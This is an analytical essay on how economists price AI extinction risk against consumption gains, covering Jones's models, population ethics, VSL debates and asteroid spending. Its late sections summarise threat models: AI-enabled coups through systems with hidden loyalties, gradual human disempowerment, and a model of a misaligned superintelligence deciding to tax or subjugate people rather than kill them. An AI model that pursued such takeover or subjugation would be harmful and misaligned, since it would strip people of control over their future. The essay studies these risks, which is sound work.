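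In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) counts years of life instead of consumption and finds a similar division. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch of superintelligence. He argues that a prioritarian, who gives extra weight to benefits for the worse off, should therefore want an earlier launch than a planner who weights everyone equally.

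A prioritarian has to decide who is worse off. If having few years left makes a person badly off, the old get priority and the best launch date is earlier. If what matters is reaching about seventy, the young get priority and the best date is significantly later. Bostrom rejects the second view, partly because of a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over. More than two-thirds of them would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value their remaining years, but it does not show whether their claim to more years is as strong as a child's.

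### Who is counted?

Population size cancels out of Jones's first model, so the planner reaches the same decision for the United States as for all humanity. But it cancels only if everyone shares in the growth as well as the risk, so the model still depends on a view about who counts. Suppose half the population gets the 10% growth and the other half gets nothing. At a 1% hazard, the average gain from the first year falls to 5% of consumption, while the expected loss stays at 6%. Under log utility, a planner who would run the AI for 40 years if everyone shared the growth would never switch it on.

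The decision also changes if AI affects population size. In Houlden's (2024) extension of Jones's paper, each percentage point of annual population growth caused by AI offsets one percentage point of the annual hazard. With a hazard of 2%, Jones's log-utility planner refuses AI. If AI also made the population grow by 1% a year, the same planner would run it for 40 years and accept a 55% chance of extinction. If population growth matched the hazard, the planner would never have a reason to stop.

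Counting animals would also change the result, because they bear some of the consequences of AI and gain nothing from higher consumption per person. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the economist and politician Andrew Leigh, gives a range of 1,000 to 100,000 vertebrates capable of feeling for every human. Leigh reports an argument that most wild animals may experience more suffering than enjoyment. If so, human survival might matter to them mainly because people could one day relieve their suffering. Economists who leave animals out of the total are making a moral judgment that does not appear in their equations.

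### What is abundance worth?

The planner uses γ to decide how much better an immensely rich life is than a comfortable one. γ looks more like a fact than the other parameters do, because economists can estimate it from how people invest and insure themselves. The blogger harsimony (2024), in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, puts the measured value at around 1.5. But those people are usually risking only part of their money, and nobody has ever observed a person choosing between a comfortable life and infinite consumption.

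Jones rejects parameter values of 1 or below partly because he dislikes the risks a planner would then accept. This is a sensible way to choose a value, but it means he is judging the parameter by its moral implications.

Houlden relays the economist Philip Trammell's doubt that utility has a fixed ceiling. An infinitely rich person a thousand years ago could not have bought modern medicine, so new products may raise the ceiling. If AI raised it from 7 to 8 and ordinary growth did not, Jones's 7.1% cutoff would become 18.8%. Whether to expect such a rise depends on what makes a life go well, which cannot be determined from market data.

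The choice of discount rate also involves a moral judgment. A rate of 5% is ordinary for comparing incomes at different dates. Applying it to lives makes Christopher Columbus's life worth more than those of all 8 billion people alive today, an example given in the Australian Treasury lecture.

### Longer lives or more people?

The moral premise with the largest effect on the cutoff is that twice as many years of life count as twice as much utility. Jones supposes that AI lengthens lives by halving the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. At γ = 2, the cutoff for an AI that brings 10% growth then rises from 4.9% to 29%, because there is a limit to the utility people can get from extra consumption but not from extra years.

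He then reduces the discount on the future almost to zero, and the cutoff for an AI that brings infinite consumption rises to 91.2%. The planner's discount rate minus the birth rate is now −0.45%. Adding the death rate gives an effective discount rate of 0.55% a year without AI and 0.05% with it. The second rate is one-eleventh of the first, so the drop in deaths alone makes the future eleven times as valuable and gives a cutoff of 1 − 1/11, or 90.9%. Infinite wealth for everyone adds the last 0.3 percentage points.

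Most of the elevenfold gain comes from people who do not exist yet. Jones keeps the birth rate fixed while fewer people die, so the population grows faster forever, and the planner counts each additional person as a gain. This assumes what philosophers call the total view, that an outcome is better if it contains more total welfare, whether because people live better lives or because there are more of them.

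Under the total view, zero in Jones's model also represents the contribution of someone who is never born, as well as the utility of someone who is dead. It therefore can't be set arbitrarily when comparing populations of different sizes, because adding a positive constant to every living person's utility would make larger populations look better.

Jones anticipates the worry about permanent population growth and answers it with a simpler example. In it, 100 million people are born each year and each lives exactly 100 years, so 10 billion are alive at any time. If AI doubles lifespans, the population settles at 20 billion. With consumption unchanged and no discounting, total welfare doubles, and the planner accepts up to a 50% chance of extinction to achieve this.

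The population in this example stops growing, but only after it has doubled, and the 50% cutoff depends entirely on that doubling. If people halved the number of births to keep the population at 10 billion, total welfare would be the same as before AI, because on the total view one person living for 200 years is worth as much as two people living for 100 each. The cutoff would then be zero, even though everyone lived twice as long.

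The rival position, the person-affecting view, holds that an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone who exists. On this view, people who are never born are not harmed by missing out on life, so the planner should count only the people alive now. Leigh takes the contrast between the two positions from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Removing births and the remaining discount from Jones's formula lowers the 91.2% cutoff to 52%. The cutoff stays high because people who already exist can expect to live twice as long.

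In Jones's simpler example, counting only existing people can even raise the cutoff. If ages are spread evenly, people have 50 years left on average. If the treatment works on everyone alive, that average rises to 150 years, so the treatment is worth up to a 67% risk of death. If it works only on people born later, those alive today should accept no risk.

Bostrom takes the person-affecting view much further. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average and that superintelligence could keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give them about 1,400 years. Launching it would then raise life expectancy as long as the risk of it immediately killing everyone was below 97%. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) likewise found that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept more risk than humanity as a whole should. A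 planner who ignores future generations leaves out the benefit of extra people, but also the loss of everyone who would have lived if humanity had not gone extinct.

Neither view has to treat every extra year as equally valuable. Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once. The planner in Jones's simpler example is indifferent at those odds. Bostrom allows for this reluctance by counting each additional year for less than the one before, with a curvature of 0.26 taken from health economics. For a plain doubling of lifespan, this lowers the acceptable risk from 50% to about 40%.

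In the version of the model that Houlden describes, individuals discount their own later years at 1% a year, and the planner discounts future generations separately. Doubling life expectancy then adds only a third to the value of a life, and the cutoff is 25%.

Planners could also give less weight to each additional person. harsimony tried this with a population that grows by 2% a year with AI and 1% without it. The planner accepts a 52% risk if welfare rises in proportion to population, 36% if it rises with the logarithm of population, and 8% if it has an upper limit. The exact figures deserve little weight, because the logarithmic result depends on the starting population, which harsimony sets to 1 for convenience. But collecting more data would not show which of the three versions to use.

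Both views have well-known problems. Parfit showed that the total view leads to what he called the repugnant conclusion, that a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living is better than a smaller one whose members flourish. In Jones's function at γ = 2, people living on $5,800 a year have a utility of about 0.1. On the total view, a world of such people would therefore be better than a world of average Americans if its population were 60 times as large. The other view implies that additional lives worth living have no moral value, which Leigh finds hard to believe. A planner who uses Jones's longevity results has to take a position in this dispute.

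### Can economists keep facts and values apart?

*An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (Robbins, 1932) makes the best-known case for keeping ethics out of economic science. Robbins rejected a popular argument for redistribution, which held that an extra pound is worth less to a rich person than to a poor one, so moving money from rich to poor raises total utility. He accepted that people value additional units of a good less the more of it they have, but he denied that anyone could compare one person's satisfaction with another's.

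Economists can find out which of two goods a man prefers by asking him or watching what he buys, but no observation can settle whether he gets more satisfaction from £1,000 than his neighbour gets from £2,000. Robbins imagined someone claiming that members of his own caste get ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as members of a lower caste. Others could call the claim hateful but could not refute it. Even if satisfactions were comparable, it would not follow that anyone ought to maximise the total.

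By this standard, a social planner who adds up everyone's utility is no longer doing science. Robbins still wanted economists to speak about policy. He thought applied economics should consist of statements of the form "If you want to do this, then you must do that." Colander, in *What Was “It” that Robbins Was Defining?*, argues that Robbins assigned policy to a separate branch, political economy, which had to include value judgments, and that economists have since forgotten this part of his message. Jones's cutoffs fit this if-then form. If you accept the total view, γ = 2 and the American value of life, then you must refuse a singularity that carries a risk above 7.1%.

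Economists after Robbins looked for a way to discuss policy without each having to defend an ethical theory. Abram Bergson and Paul Samuelson proposed the social welfare function, a formula that ranks outcomes using whatever ethical judgments its user supplies. The planner's objective in the AI models is one such function. Dasgupta (2005), in *What Do Economists Analyze and Why*, observes that economists write as though they agree on values and disagree only about facts, and that some ethicists have concluded from this that economics must be an ethical desert. He replies that Bergson and Samuelson had already given the subject its ethical foundations.

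In *Facts, Theories, Values and Destitution in the Works of Sir Partha Dasgupta*, Putnam and Walsh (2007) reply that Bergson and Samuelson were trying to help economists avoid ethical commitments altogether. In *Entanglement throughout Economic Science*, Putnam and Walsh (2009) go further and argue that facts and values are so entangled that it makes no sense to treat welfare economics as a separate branch. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had developed the idea of entanglement in an earlier book. According to Times Higher Education's *A split path to a single unified truth*, he still distinguishes factual claims from evaluative ones, but thinks each kind usually contains something of the other.

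The value of a statistical life seems to support Robbins's view that economists can separate facts from value judgments. The rate at which Americans trade money for safety is a fact, but whether a planner should use it in decisions about humanity's survival is a value judgment. An economist can defend a claim about the rate without defending this use of it.

The zero point of utility is harder to separate into fact and moral judgment. Most people who live on less than $5,700 a year want to go on living, which is a good reason to reject a utility curve on which they would be better off dead. So a fact about what people want counts against a judgment about what their lives are worth. Robbins could point out that it does so only if one also believes that people's own wishes decide whether their lives are worth living, but few people can think about whether a life is worth living without believing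 something of the kind.

This dispute matters less for the AI models than its intensity suggests. Putnam and Robbins would agree that 7.1% is not a factual finding, but they would disagree about whether an economist can list all the value judgments at the start and then proceed neutrally. For Jones's model, the list would be long and would have to include the decision to add people's utilities together.

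### Do readers notice the judgments?

Modellers can reasonably reply that anyone who writes about AI policy makes moral judgments, and that a judgment written as a parameter is easier to find and change than one buried in prose. harsimony argues similarly that explicit models generally improve debates, and the post is good evidence for this. In its second paragraph, harsimony names the total utilitarian planner, then replaces the population term and shows how much the answer changes. Houlden also identifies the longevity result as a consequence of total utilitarianism. Neither writer could have done this with an essay describing longer lives as worth "considerable risk".

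Both harsimony and Houlden rebuilt the equations, but the SIEPR article, which Stanford's business school first published in 2024, was meant for a much wider audience. It explains that halving mortality raises the acceptable risk from 4% to 25% or more, and that people would be much more willing to gamble for a chance to live to 200. It does not mention that the planner counts additional people as a gain, so a reader would take the result to be about what individuals want for themselves.

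This reading is defensible for the figures in the article, which shows a weakness in the modellers' reply. Jones's baseline sets the discount rate minus the birth rate at 1%. A planner who ignores future people and discounts at 1% gets the same cutoffs as one who counts people born at a rate of 1% a year and discounts at 2%. Even a reader who finds the number in the paper and understands it cannot tell which of these two quite different moral positions produced the answer. The difference shows only when Jones lowers the number below zero.

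Even when a paper states its moral premise plainly, readers may cite the result without it. Bostrom's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* is subtitled "Mundane Considerations for Existing People", and he writes that his analysis does not on its own imply particular policies. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström nevertheless describes the paper as an argument for AI accelerationism. A commenter on the paper's online version predicted that people would quote it as vague support for going faster, then fall back on the narrow calculation when challenged. Bostrom replied that he does not regard the person-affecting stance as correct all things considered, and studies it as one possible component of a more complex view.

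## Can human extinction be priced against gains in consumption?

The models base the value of a human life on how people deal with small, everyday dangers. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley describe two ways to estimate the value of a statistical life (VSL). Researchers can ask people what they would pay to reduce their risk of dying this year, often by 1 in 10,000. They can also observe how much people spend on bike helmets, smoke alarms and airbags, and how much extra employers pay for risky work such as servicing nuclear reactors. The US Department of Transportation's main VSL estimate for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

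In each case, people trade some of their own money for a small change in their own risk, and they can expect the rest of the world to carry on whatever happens to them. In the Australian Treasury lecture, Leigh defends the VSL as a way to value small reductions in risk, not as a market price on a unique life. That description fits road safety well, but using the figure to value the death of everyone requires several further assumptions, and critics have challenged different ones.

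### Small risks and large ones

Someone who would pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of death would have to pay $10 million to escape certain death at the same rate. Hardly anyone has that much money, so most people could not pay that rate to remove a large risk.

Jones avoids this mistake by using the VSL to fix one point on a utility curve, which then determines what larger risks are worth. The table applies his curve for γ = 2 to a person who consumes $40,000 a year and faces a single, immediate risk of death. The amounts are per year for the rest of the person's life.

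| Risk of death | Value at the small-risk rate | Most the person would pay to remove it | Least the person would take to accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $24 | $24 | $24 |
| 1% | $2,400 | $2,260 | $2,580 |
| 10% | $24,000 | $15,000 | $80,000 |
| 20% | $48,000 | $21,800 | No amount is enough |

The objection that the VSL holds only for small changes is therefore weak against a model of a 1% risk, but much stronger against a model of a 10% or 20% risk. Only the top row resembles choices that economists have studied, and the other rows follow from the shape of the utility curve. Log utility fits the top row equally well, but it implies that the same person would accept the 10% risk for an extra $38,000 a year instead of $80,000.

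In the spending model, Jones first derives an approximate formula that treats the value of an extra dollar as constant, which implies spending 40% of GDP a year on safety. He points out that the approximation breaks down for numbers this large. His full solution is 15.8% of GDP, which is lower because each additional dollar buys less safety and giving up consumption hurts more as people have less of it.

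### Paying for safety and being paid to accept danger

The last two columns of the table diverge because people can pay only what they have, while there is no limit to the compensation they can demand. Surveys often find an even wider gap than standard utility theory predicts. In theory, regulators can usually ignore the difference for small risks. For a 10% risk of extinction, they would have to choose between $15,000 and $80,000, even though both figures reflect the same person's preferences.

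The choice depends on whether the public or the AI company has the right. If people have a right not to face the danger, the company should have to offer them enough to make the risk acceptable. If the company has a right to build its system, people who want protection should have to pay for it. The value of a statistical life (VSL) does not determine which of them has the right.

Jones's adoption model compares the danger with the gains people would receive for accepting it, while the spending model in his other paper calculates what people would give up to be safer. The second approach is reasonable if nobody can stop AI development. But a government that could prohibit dangerous systems would understate its citizens' objections if it considered only what they could afford to pay for protection.

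### Ten per cent of people, or a 10% chance of everyone

In the conclusion of *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones acknowledges that his planner treats "10% of the population dies each period" as equivalent to a 10% chance of human extinction. For each individual, both mean a 10% chance of dying. He adds that many people feel the two should not count equally, and that accounting for this could lead to more cautious cutoffs.

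With 8 billion people alive, the expected number of deaths is 800 million whether 10% of people are certain to die or there is a 10% chance that everyone dies. But if 10% die, more than 7 billion people survive to have children and continue the work of the dead, whereas extinction leaves nobody to do either. According to a summary of Jones's lecture at Markus' Academy (2023), a total utilitarian planner treats both kinds of mortality the same way.

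Even a planner who counts future generations would be indifferent between these outcomes because of how Jones models population. Births are a fixed percentage of the people alive, so killing a tenth of the population also removes a tenth of every later generation. Real populations can recover. The Black Death killed about a third of Europeans, but Europe's population eventually grew far beyond its previous size. Under Jones's formula, every later generation of Europeans would have been about a third smaller than without the plague.

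If populations can recover, a planner who values future generations should consider a 10% chance of extinction worse than the certain death of 10% of people. The two are equally bad only to someone whose sole concern is the risk to people alive now.

If the model counted the end of humanity as an additional loss, as large as all the welfare people would have had without AI, the cutoff for infinite consumption at γ = 2 would fall from 7.1% to 3.7%. In Jones's example of AI doubling lifespans, the acceptable risk would fall from 50% to 33%. The size of this additional loss is invented, but leaving it out of the model is also a choice.

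Part of that loss would fall on people who do not yet exist. Leigh points out in the Australian Treasury lecture that they cannot buy insurance or show in any market what they would pay for humanity to survive. The loss would also include things people share, such as languages, scientific research and institutions. Someone who buys an airbag is not paying to preserve these, because they would survive the buyer's death.

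Shulman and Thornley think cost-benefit analysis can include some of what is missing by counting what people would pay to uphold their moral commitments. One precedent is the US Department of Justice's assessment of a rule on access to buildings, which considered what people who do not use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do.

One reason to exclude what people would pay to benefit others is that they also care about what those benefits cost the recipients, and the two concerns cancel out. Shulman and Thornley reply that the concerns don't cancel out for future generations, who will not pay for protection bought today. If Americans would each give an average of $5 a year for humanity's long-term prospects, the government could justify spending $1.65 billion a year on projects such as refuges where survivors could rebuild civilisation.

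This widens the range of things that governments can price, but it still measures how much living people care about the future, which may be much less than the future is worth. Their concern also depends on what they are thinking about. In a survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, 23% of people judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when researchers prompted people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. It would be hard to price the loss reliably from answers that vary this much.

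### Risks nobody agreed to

A worker can, at least in principle, turn down a dangerous job, and receives extra pay for taking it. Most people exposed to extinction risk from AI have no comparable choice. In *Pricing the Priceless*, the legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling and the economist Frank Ackerman (2002) raised a similar complaint about cost-benefit analysis of environmental regulation. They call it "a deeply flawed method" and object that it creates a market in human lives without the consent of the people affected.

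Economists can reply that every safety budget implies some price for a life, even if no one states it. This is a good reply when a government is deciding how much protection to buy, but it does not show that the government may expose people to a new danger whenever the total benefits are large enough.

Contractualists, who follow the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, hold that an act is wrong if it violates principles that nobody could reasonably reject. They compare individuals' complaints instead of adding them up. But they disagree about whether to judge a complaint by the risk a person faces beforehand (the ex ante view) or by the harm that eventually happens (the ex post view).

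Steuwer's *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* discusses a case in which a hazard has to be released over either Florida or California. If it is released over Florida, Bob Johnson will certainly lose his leg. If it is released over California, 40 million people will face a small risk of death. Suppose one of them is sure to die, but nobody knows who. Bob has the strongest complaint on the ex ante view, because each Californian faces only a tiny risk, but on the ex post view the Californian who dies has a stronger one.

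On the ex ante view, the Californians' complaints are small because the risk is spread over many people. Extinction risk can't be spread like this, since a 5% chance that everyone dies gives each person a 5% chance of dying. That is 500 times the 1-in-10,000 risk in a typical VSL study. Everyone therefore has a serious complaint even on this more permissive view, unless AI offers them something that outweighs the risk.

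Here the ex ante view resembles Jones's calculation, except that large gains for some people cannot cancel other people's complaints. A planner who applied the average American's cutoff would override the refusal of richer people, whose cutoffs are lower. Richer people do not have a veto under the ex ante view, because someone who is poor or dying could also complain about losing the benefits of AI. But a contractualist has to compare these complaints directly.

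Suikkanen argues in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* that both views lead to unacceptable results in some cases. His proposed alternative counts both the harms that occur and the risks people have to live under. On this view, people who survived a dangerous transition to AI would still have a complaint about having faced the danger. Jones's models don't count exposure to the risk as a harm to survivors.

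Many accounts of why society may permit dangerous but useful activities rely on compensating the victims. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the ex ante view cannot explain why victims are owed compensation for the harm they eventually suffer. Extinction would leave nobody to pay or receive compensation, so it would have to come beforehand, perhaps as a share in the growth from AI. Jones assumes that everyone gets such a share, but nothing in the models would make companies or governments provide it.

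Requiring every individual's consent would probably have ruled out agriculture and the Industrial Revolution, so consent to AI would have to be collective. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes a statement that tens of thousands of people signed in late 2025. It called for a ban on superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe. Even a vote would exclude children and future generations, and the majority could impose a risk on a minority that rejects it. Jones's models treat a 5% risk the same whether people voted for it or never heard about it.

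International law offers another way to limit what a favourable cost-benefit total can justify. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) bases its case for regulating AI partly on the right to life, which it treats as the core right from which other human rights follow. The prohibition on taking life applies only to state agents, so it would not by itself restrain a private company. The right to life also supports using AI to improve health, which UNESCO encourages states to do. It would therefore give a government reasons both for and against delaying a life-saving system that might cause extinction.

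### What asteroid budgets imply

If governments valued preventing extinction as Jones does in his models, their spending on other threats to humanity should reflect it. The economist Judith Chevalier tests this with asteroids. Like dangerous AI, a large asteroid could kill everyone, and a country that prevents an impact also protects people in other countries.

Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, notes that Congress told NASA in 2005 to find and track at least 90% of near-Earth objects 140 metres or larger by 2020, but at first provided little money. Serious work on deflecting asteroids began in 2015. In 2022, NASA's DART mission changed the path of an asteroid that was large enough to destroy a city but posed no threat to Earth.

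She uses a yearly probability of 1 in 700,000 for an asteroid impact that might cause civilisation to collapse and 1 in 20,000 for one that would cause mass casualties in a smaller area. The United States covers about 2% of the Earth's surface, so she counts 2% of the second probability. She adds this to the first and gets a yearly risk of 2.4 in a million that an asteroid destroys the United States or a substantial part of it.

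Chevalier guesses that American spending has permanently halved this risk, a reduction of 1.2 in 100,000 over ten years. Across 340 million Americans, that saves about 4,100 lives in expectation. She puts the total cost at a generous $3 billion, or about $0.75 million per life. Jones's benchmark is ten times higher, at $7.5 million. He lowers the usual $10 million because the danger arrives a decade later, when a 40-year-old would have 30 years left instead of 40.

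Chevalier has to assume constant returns to treat $0.75 million as the value Congress placed on a life, meaning the last dollar spent reduced the risk as much as the first. If later dollars achieved less, Congress must have been willing to pay more per life than the average suggests. The implied value would also be higher if DART worked better than people expected when they funded it, or if the calculation included future monitoring costs. She thinks spending would probably still look low compared with standard VSL figures.

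She also simplifies by counting a city-destroying impact on the United States as though it killed all Americans. Leaving those impacts out raises the figure to about $1.2 million per life. But she counts only ten years of a permanent reduction in risk, and no lives outside the United States, which makes the programme look less valuable than it is. The tenfold gap is rough, but only large errors in one direction would close it.

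Chevalier estimates that European governments spend about half as much per person as the United States does. GDP per person and estimates of the VSL are also about half as high in Europe, so European and American spending fall short of their respective benchmarks by a similar proportion.

She offers two explanations. People may consider extinction less bad than the sum of all the individual deaths. Or they may care about it a great deal but misjudge small probabilities, and so put too little pressure on politicians to spend more. In a 2023 Pew survey, 60% of American adults thought asteroid defence should be NASA's highest priority, and 9% thought NASA should not work on it. Those answers fit the second explanation better, though respondents did not have to pay for what they endorsed.

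Pandemic spending is another reason to prefer the second explanation. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. At that cost, reducing the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth up to $32 billion a year, but the country spent about $3 billion on biosecurity in 2019. A pandemic like Covid-19 leaves almost everyone alive, so indifference to extinction cannot explain why governments spend so little on preventing one. They may neglect asteroids for the same reason they neglect pandemics.

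Chevalier's test is therefore weak evidence that Jones puts too high a value on avoiding extinction. She accepts that his estimates of what governments should spend may be right if extinction is as bad as the sum of individual deaths. The test is a stronger reason to doubt that governments will spend that much, especially since each country can leave others to pay.

### The case for more spending

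Shulman and Thornley use the value of a statistical life (VSL) to argue that governments should do far more to prevent catastrophes, even if those governments ignore future generations. They consider disasters that would kill at least 5 billion people and propose measures such as prototype vaccines, early detection of new pathogens, steps to prevent nuclear war, and research on AI safety. They expect these measures to cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years and to reduce the risk of such a disaster by at least 0.1 percentage points.

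With a world population of under 9 billion, each American's risk of death would fall by at least 0.055 percentage points. This would save an expected 181,500 lives among 330 million Americans. At $7 million each, the lowest Department of Transportation figure, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley assume that the government pays all the costs immediately and receives the benefits only after ten years. Discounted at 7% a year, the benefits are worth $646 billion, of which about $517 billion goes to Americans already alive.

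The cost and the VSL are better supported than the reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley say it is plausible that the measures would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least 1 in 1,000 of the possible worlds consistent with present evidence. With their cautious figures, the programme would break even at a risk reduction of about 1 in 1,600, which leaves little room for error. They consider a reduction of 0.5 percentage points more realistic, which would make the benefits more than five times the costs. Also using the $11.8 million VSL and a 3% discount rate raises the ratio to over 20.

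Most of the money would go to preventing pandemics. AI safety and governance would receive at most $10 billion. On the same cautious assumptions, that spending would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. That is a much easier standard to meet, though it still requires evidence that the research would work.

This use of the VSL avoids most of the objections to pricing extinction. Spread over the decade, the reduction in each American's risk is about 1 in 20,000 a year, which is within the range that VSL studies examine. The government is buying safety, so the appropriate measure is what people would pay for it, and the purchase does not expose anyone to a new risk of extinction. The calculation leaves out future generations, but counting them would only strengthen the case.

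Shulman and Thornley also argue that voters could accept such a policy. Cost-benefit analysis starts from what people are willing to pay, so the policies it supports seldom require them to give up much more than is in their own interest. US agencies have had to use it for major regulations since the Reagan administration. A government that instead treated the loss of future generations as overwhelmingly important might cut Social Security to pay for permanently isolated colonies, and would soon lose most of its support.

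The argument works for a programme costing $40 billion a year, or about 0.13% of US GDP. Jones's baseline of 15.8% of GDP would cost more than 100 times as much. Voters might well accept the first cost and reject the second, even though both calculations use a similar value of life.

### Is the price too high or too low?

The VSL probably understates what is at stake in decisions about protection. It leaves out future generations and everything that people hope will outlast them. It may also undervalue deaths from especially dreadful causes. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the UK Treasury have recommended a higher VSL for cancer than for accidents, because dying of cancer tends to be more unpleasant. Shulman and Thornley suggest the same adjustment for nuclear winter and engineered pandemics. However, American figures overstate what people in most other countries would pay, so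 a worldwide budget based on them could exceed what people are willing to pay.

A higher VSL makes less difference when AI might also save lives. With lifespans unchanged, doubling the value of a year of life roughly halves Jones's cutoff for infinite consumption at γ = 2. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change lowers the cutoff only from 30% to 28%, because it raises the value of both the years people could lose and the years they gain. The summary from Markus' Academy calls this a trade of "lives vs lives".

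When extinction risk is weighed against gains in consumption, the value placed on each life matters less than whether losing everyone at once is worse than losing the same number of people separately. Studies of the value of a statistical life (VSL) cannot show whether it is worse, because none of the people whose choices they record were choosing between those two outcomes.

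## What do the models leave out by allowing only extinction or prosperity?

Lashkari (2025), in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, writes both of Jones's papers as a single formula. The planner chooses an action, a, that makes this total as large as possible:

π(a) × u(catastrophe) + (1 − π(a)) × u(no catastrophe)

Here π(a) is the probability of catastrophe, u is utility, and the action a is either how long to use AI or how much to spend on safety. In both papers, the only possible outcomes are that everyone dies or that humanity survives and nothing has gone wrong.

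Lashkari asks about existential catastrophes "not ending in death", such as mass unemployment caused by automation, the concentration of economic and political power, and the loss of the fulfilment people find in work. Jones also writes in his introduction that a misaligned superintelligence might leave humans behind or even annihilate them, but his equations include only annihilation.

When a model leaves out a possible outcome, the planner has to count it as one of the outcomes that remain. In Jones's model, everyone who survives shares in the growth from AI, so a permanent dictatorship that feeds its subjects well would count as a success.

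The loss of fulfilling work is the mildest item on Lashkari's list, but even that could reverse the planner's decision. In Jones's singularity case with γ = 2, utility depends only on consumption, so a person with infinite consumption has a utility of 7 a year whether or not they have anything worthwhile to do. Suppose that losing their work and sense of purpose lowered people's utility by half a point a year. The total for a successful singularity would fall from 350 to 325, the same as without AI. A permanent loss of about 7% of everyone's wellbeing would therefore cancel the benefit of infinite wealth, even with no risk of extinction. Many people would be glad never to work again, though, so the correction might instead raise the total.

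### Surviving without power

People could also survive but lose control of their future. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group could use AI to seize a country. In the past, anyone trying to take over a state needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the government running, and if enough of them refused, the attempt could fail. AI that can do those jobs would remove this protection.

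They describe several ways AI could enable a coup. The head of a government or an AI company might replace staff with AI systems that obey only them. Someone might build a hidden loyalty into a system that other people later trust with weapons or administration. Or a few people might have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons. The AI in these scenarios can be perfectly aligned with the person who controls it. Research that makes AI more obedient would reduce the risk of machines taking over, but it would not prevent such a coup and could make one easier.

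The risk of a coup is also hard to separate from the risk of extinction. A reader of *AI-enabled coups* argues that people who attempt one would have to trust their AI systems with a lot of power, and could not easily use other humans to control those systems. If the systems had goals of their own, the plotters would have made it much easier for them to take over.

People can lose power without anyone seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they need human participation. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want. Losses in one area can speed up losses in another. For instance, a government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less to fear from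 its voters, which makes it easier for those companies to change the law in their favour.

Growiec and Prettner explain why people might hand decisions to AI. Doing so saves a firm money and helps it gain customers, while a firm that insists on slower human judgment may go out of business. Each decision to delegate makes sense for whoever makes it, even if nobody would have chosen the overall result. They expect the handover to be irreversible because AI capabilities grow much faster than human ones.

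The argument is weakest for the period before the handover is complete. Voters would still have legal power while their economic importance was falling, and they could use that power to tax AI companies or reserve certain decisions for humans. It is uncertain whether they would act in time, partly because consumption could keep rising for decades while their influence declined, so they might see little to complain about. Those decades would count as a success in a model that measures success by consumption, and the loss of influence would not change Jones's annual hazard.

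### Would a superintelligence keep people alive?

Thompson (2026) argues in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* that even an AI with no concern for people might prefer ruling them to killing them. He assumes that the AI is misaligned, wants resources and is too strong for any government to punish. His model borrows from theories of why dictators tax their subjects when they could rob them.

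Suppose the AI could seize everything people own, for a gain of 100. They would then have little reason or ability to produce more, so it could take only 20 in each later period. If it instead left them enough to carry on working, it could take 50 every time. In general, taxing is the better choice if

d × (S − s) ≥ S − T

where S is the gain from seizing everything, s is what remains to take in each later period, T is the yearly tax and d is how much the AI values a gain next year relative to the same gain now. With these numbers, the AI should tax if d is at least 0.625. Thompson expects it to be more patient than that, since software does not age and people can back it up. He also considers AIs that compete for human subjects, who can flee from the greediest, and an AI that has to pay people in advance because it can't steal what they have not yet made.

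All of this depends on people producing something the AI wants. Thompson appeals to comparative advantage, the principle that a less capable producer can still be worth trading with because the more capable one has better uses for its time. But people also need food, land and energy. If an AI could get more from those resources by using them itself, it would have no economic reason to leave them to humans. Growiec and Prettner expect machines to eventually undercut human workers on price, which would remove much of the incentive Thompson relies on.

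If Thompson is right, extinction is less likely than many people fear, and subjugation is more likely. He thinks that even an AI that enslaved people would provide healthcare and education if these made them more productive, and would avoid torture that made them less so. Whether the planner should welcome this shift in the odds depends on how life under such a ruler compares with no life.

### Adding a third outcome

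A small extension of Jones's singularity case shows how much these outcomes could matter. With γ = 2, total welfare is 325 without AI and 350 if AI succeeds, so U_AI is about 1.077 times U0 and the cutoff for extinction is 7.1%. Now add a 5% chance that people survive in some lasting bad condition, such as a permanent tyranny, and let B be total welfare in that condition. The planner should adopt AI if

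(0.95 − δ) × 350 + 0.05 × B > 325

where δ is again the one-time risk of extinction. The cutoff depends on B:

| How good is the bad outcome? | B | Largest acceptable extinction risk |
|---|---|---|
| Half as good as a future without AI | 162.5 | 4.5% |
| Worth nothing | 0 | 2.1% |
| As bad as a future without AI is good | −325 | None |

In the last row, the planner would refuse AI even if it had no chance of causing extinction. The cutoff reaches zero when B is −150, equivalent to a utility of −3 a year forever. The average American today gets 6 a year, so the bad outcome only has to be a life half as bad as theirs is good.

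These results are so sensitive because the potential gain is small. Going from 325 to 350 raises total welfare by less than 8%, and a 5% chance of a worthless future removes 17.5 of the 25 points gained. Under log utility, where the benefits of a singularity have no limit, the same third outcome would hardly matter unless it was infinitely bad.

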